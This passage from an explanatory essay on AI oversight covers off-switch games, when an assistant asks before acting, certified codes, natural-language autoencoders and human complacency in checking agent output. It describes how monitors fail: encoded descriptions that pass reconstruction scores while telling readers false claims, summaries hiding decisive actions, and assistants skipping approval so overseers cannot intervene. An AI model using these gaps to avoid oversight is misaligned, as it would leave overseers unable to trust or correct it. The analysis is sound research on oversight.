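An overseer may also want to stop an action before it happens. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models an assistant that can act, ask the principal for approval, or shut itself down. The assistant and principal share one payoff. If the principal is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, asking never lowers that payoff.

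*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each party knows something the other doesn't. In its main example, an assistant has code that will delete files. The principal knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0. The table gives the payoff from running it.

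| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the principal can decide only by the version. The best rule is then to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The principal can no longer stop legacy code on version 2.0, but that mistake loses only 1, while running legacy code on version 1.0 gains 3. A principal who knows this rule can also infer from a question that the code is modern.

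If the assistant can tell the principal which type of code it has, the principal can approve exactly the two compatible combinations, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant can ask every time. But the pair would also average 2 if the principal announced the version and the assistant decided alone. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make every decision with no loss of payoff. An overseer who wants the principal to keep the decision should therefore make sure the assistant tells the principal everything it has observed.

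When the assistant can't tell the principal everything, a larger vocabulary can make it ask less. In another example, the assistant makes one of three findings, and the principal is in one of four equally likely situations. The table gives the payoff from acting, multiplied by the probability of the finding.

| Principal's situation | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Finding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
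| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for the principal to approve only in situation 4, which gives an average reward of 30/4. With two messages, the assistant can use one for finding 1 and the other for finding 2, and act on finding 3 without asking. This raises the average to 39/4. Findings 1 and 2 can be made arbitrarily rare, so one extra message can turn an assistant that always asks into one that almost never asks. With three messages, the assistant can again ask every time, and the average rises to 41/4.

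With two messages, the published numbers produce a tie between asking every time and asking less. The assistant could ask every time, using one message for finding 1 and the other for findings 2 and 3, and the average would again be 39/4. If the payoff for finding 3 in situation 3 were 1.5 instead of 1, asking less would be strictly better, so the general claim still holds.

In these examples the assistant asks less because that serves the shared goal. Garber and colleagues argue that there may still be reason to object, because a payoff function may leave out some of what the principal cares about, and then the chance to intervene has value that the calculation omits. An overseer can't assume that a better vocabulary will preserve that chance. It may be safer to reward preserving it directly, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does by penalizing any first move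 that permanently removes future options. The results of Garber and colleagues also assume a single round, no penalty for asking questions, and a pair that has found the best possible plan.

Asking helps only if the principal understands why the assistant is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a failing shelf bracket. Taking an item from the shelf is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so by the operator's estimate the expected value of going ahead is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49.

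If the operator treats the robot's question as routine, they will let the robot continue. The robot expects this and doesn't ask, because asking has a downside. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator will stop it when it asks. An overseer could tell these two conventions apart by altering messages, for example by sending the question during a drill and watching what the operator does.

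### Plain language, certified codes or translation

An overseer can require ordinary language, allow efficient codes that pass certification, or let the parties communicate as they like and translate the messages afterwards.

Ordinary language works best for messages that are rare and important, because anyone can read it without a codebook and it can describe a fault that nobody anticipated. Its main drawback is that it takes the reader's attention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) found, in user studies of an agent that operates a computer, that people missed small but consequential errors when they read a detailed list of its steps with summaries in between. Shorter reports take less attention, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred. Ordinary words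 can also drift in meaning, so a policy of using ordinary language needs testing too.

Fixed fields can leave less free text to check. In one message format from *MASBench* (2026), software fills in a line with an agent's position, load and goal, and a second line gives an observation from the available evidence. A language model then adds one short sentence. The software rejects unsupported coordinates and invented quantities. A fault report could similarly take its severity from sensor readings, so the assistant would write only the explanation. But the software can check a claim only against what the sensors record.

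Certified codes work best for frequent messages about a short, stable list of situations that an overseer can reproduce on demand. However, they require retesting, lose some vocabulary, and have no word for situations outside the list.

Translation is most useful when the overseer can't choose the code, or when something has already gone wrong and investigators need leads. The best current evidence about translation comes from natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity instead of its messages. One network describes a pattern of activity in English, a second tries to rebuild the pattern from that description, and training rewards both for accuracy in the rebuilt pattern. The two networks resemble the sender and receiver in a signaling game, with the overseer as an onlooker.

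Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that accurate rebuilding can't guarantee a truthful description. Let V be the network that writes descriptions, R the one that rebuilds the pattern, and σ any consistent swap of one text for another. If V's descriptions pass through σ and R reverses the swap before reading them, the result is

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

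The rebuilt pattern stays the same, and so does every score based on it, but a person now reads different claims. This is the swapped-tags problem again, in a system meant to make a model readable.

Denamganaï then tested how much the descriptions help a reader, using about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The reader, usually another model, had to rank a true account of a conversation above eight false ones. A score of 0% means the description didn't help, and 100% means a perfect ranking. When the false accounts came from other conversations, readers scored 58% to 74% for Qwen. When the false accounts were copies of the true one with one or two claims changed, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

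So the translations conveyed the topic but lost most of the details. An overseer relying on a translator like this might learn that a message concerns a fault, but not whether the fault is serious.

A private code between the writing and reading networks doesn't explain the poor results. Denamganaï ran a version of the fresh-receiver check, replacing the network that reads the descriptions with one trained alongside a different writer. For Qwen, the replacement did no worse than the original reader. For Gemma, the original reader did better than the replacement when the descriptions kept their original wording, but it still separated true descriptions from false ones poorly.

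Reading the original conversation can't settle some questions. In another test, the overseer wanted to know whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple statistical probe could find this in the model's internal activity, but the written descriptions never mentioned the hint. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that such descriptions also contain false claims about the model's input, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. The paper also reports that they can include concepts the researchers hadn't thought to look for, so they are still useful as leads.

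*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a translator built for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, reconstructing their activity nearly as well. Denamganaï's proof implies that this measure can't show whether the descriptions are still true, so an overseer should retest them after an update.

One channel can combine the policies. In the faulty-system example, the assistant reports that everything is normal nine times in ten, and a certified code is enough for those reports. When there is a fault, the assistant should describe it in a sentence and give its severity in a fixed field. Translation is the weakest of the three as a routine safeguard, because its errors are hardest to notice in the close cases where the overseer most needs it.

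### Will principals keep checking?

All of these checks take effort, and a channel that usually works gives people little reason to continue. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes five ways of using an AI system:

- working through its reasoning critically before accepting a conclusion
- developing the result together over several rounds
- auditing each output before using it
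- checking only when the stakes are high
- accepting outputs by default

In Hila's model, people switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the reports, what errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. The merged fault code would make a principal more likely to accept reports by default, because someone who audits 50 reports at random has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. After such an audit, their trust would rise and further checking would seem like wasted effort.

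Competition adds to the pressure. Hila models two users, each of whom can check responsibly or delegate freely, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each user does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both checked. A careful team that shares its records with a careless one does the extra work and still inherits the other team's errors. Hila expresses the benefit of delegating when n people do so as

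U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C the effort involved and r the gain from working the same way as everyone else. Suppose that quality falls as delegation spreads, because errors multiply and people lose the skill to spot them. The benefit to each user still grows as long as r is larger than the fall in P/C that each additional user causes. People can therefore keep switching to delegation while the results get worse. Hila calls this lock-in.

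The model is theoretical, and it assumes the order of payoffs that creates the dilemma. A principal who would personally suffer the consequences of a missed grave fault has a stronger reason to check than Hila's users do. But experiments suggest that people may not realize when their checking has become inadequate. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence.

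One of 12 people interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Expertise may not prevent this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Some checks must happen whatever the message says, because a principal who checks only when the stakes are high has to judge the stakes from the channel that needs checking. Under the merged code, for example, a principal who investigates only the reports that read "gravely faulty" will never investigate anything.

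The overseer doesn't need to check many reports if it samples each kind of message separately. One in five "faulty" reports hides a grave fault, so checking 11 of them gives a better than 90% chance of finding one. Reaching the same chance by sampling at random from the whole log would require 114 checks. The overseer should also sample the "fine" reports, because a different code might hide grave faults in those.

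Hila proposes that institutions counter lock-in by changing the payoffs through audits, disclosure rules and penalties. These audits could include planted faults, which might also keep principals alert. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed became more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. It is unclear how long such caution lasts, so an organization that relies on planted faults should keep planting them.
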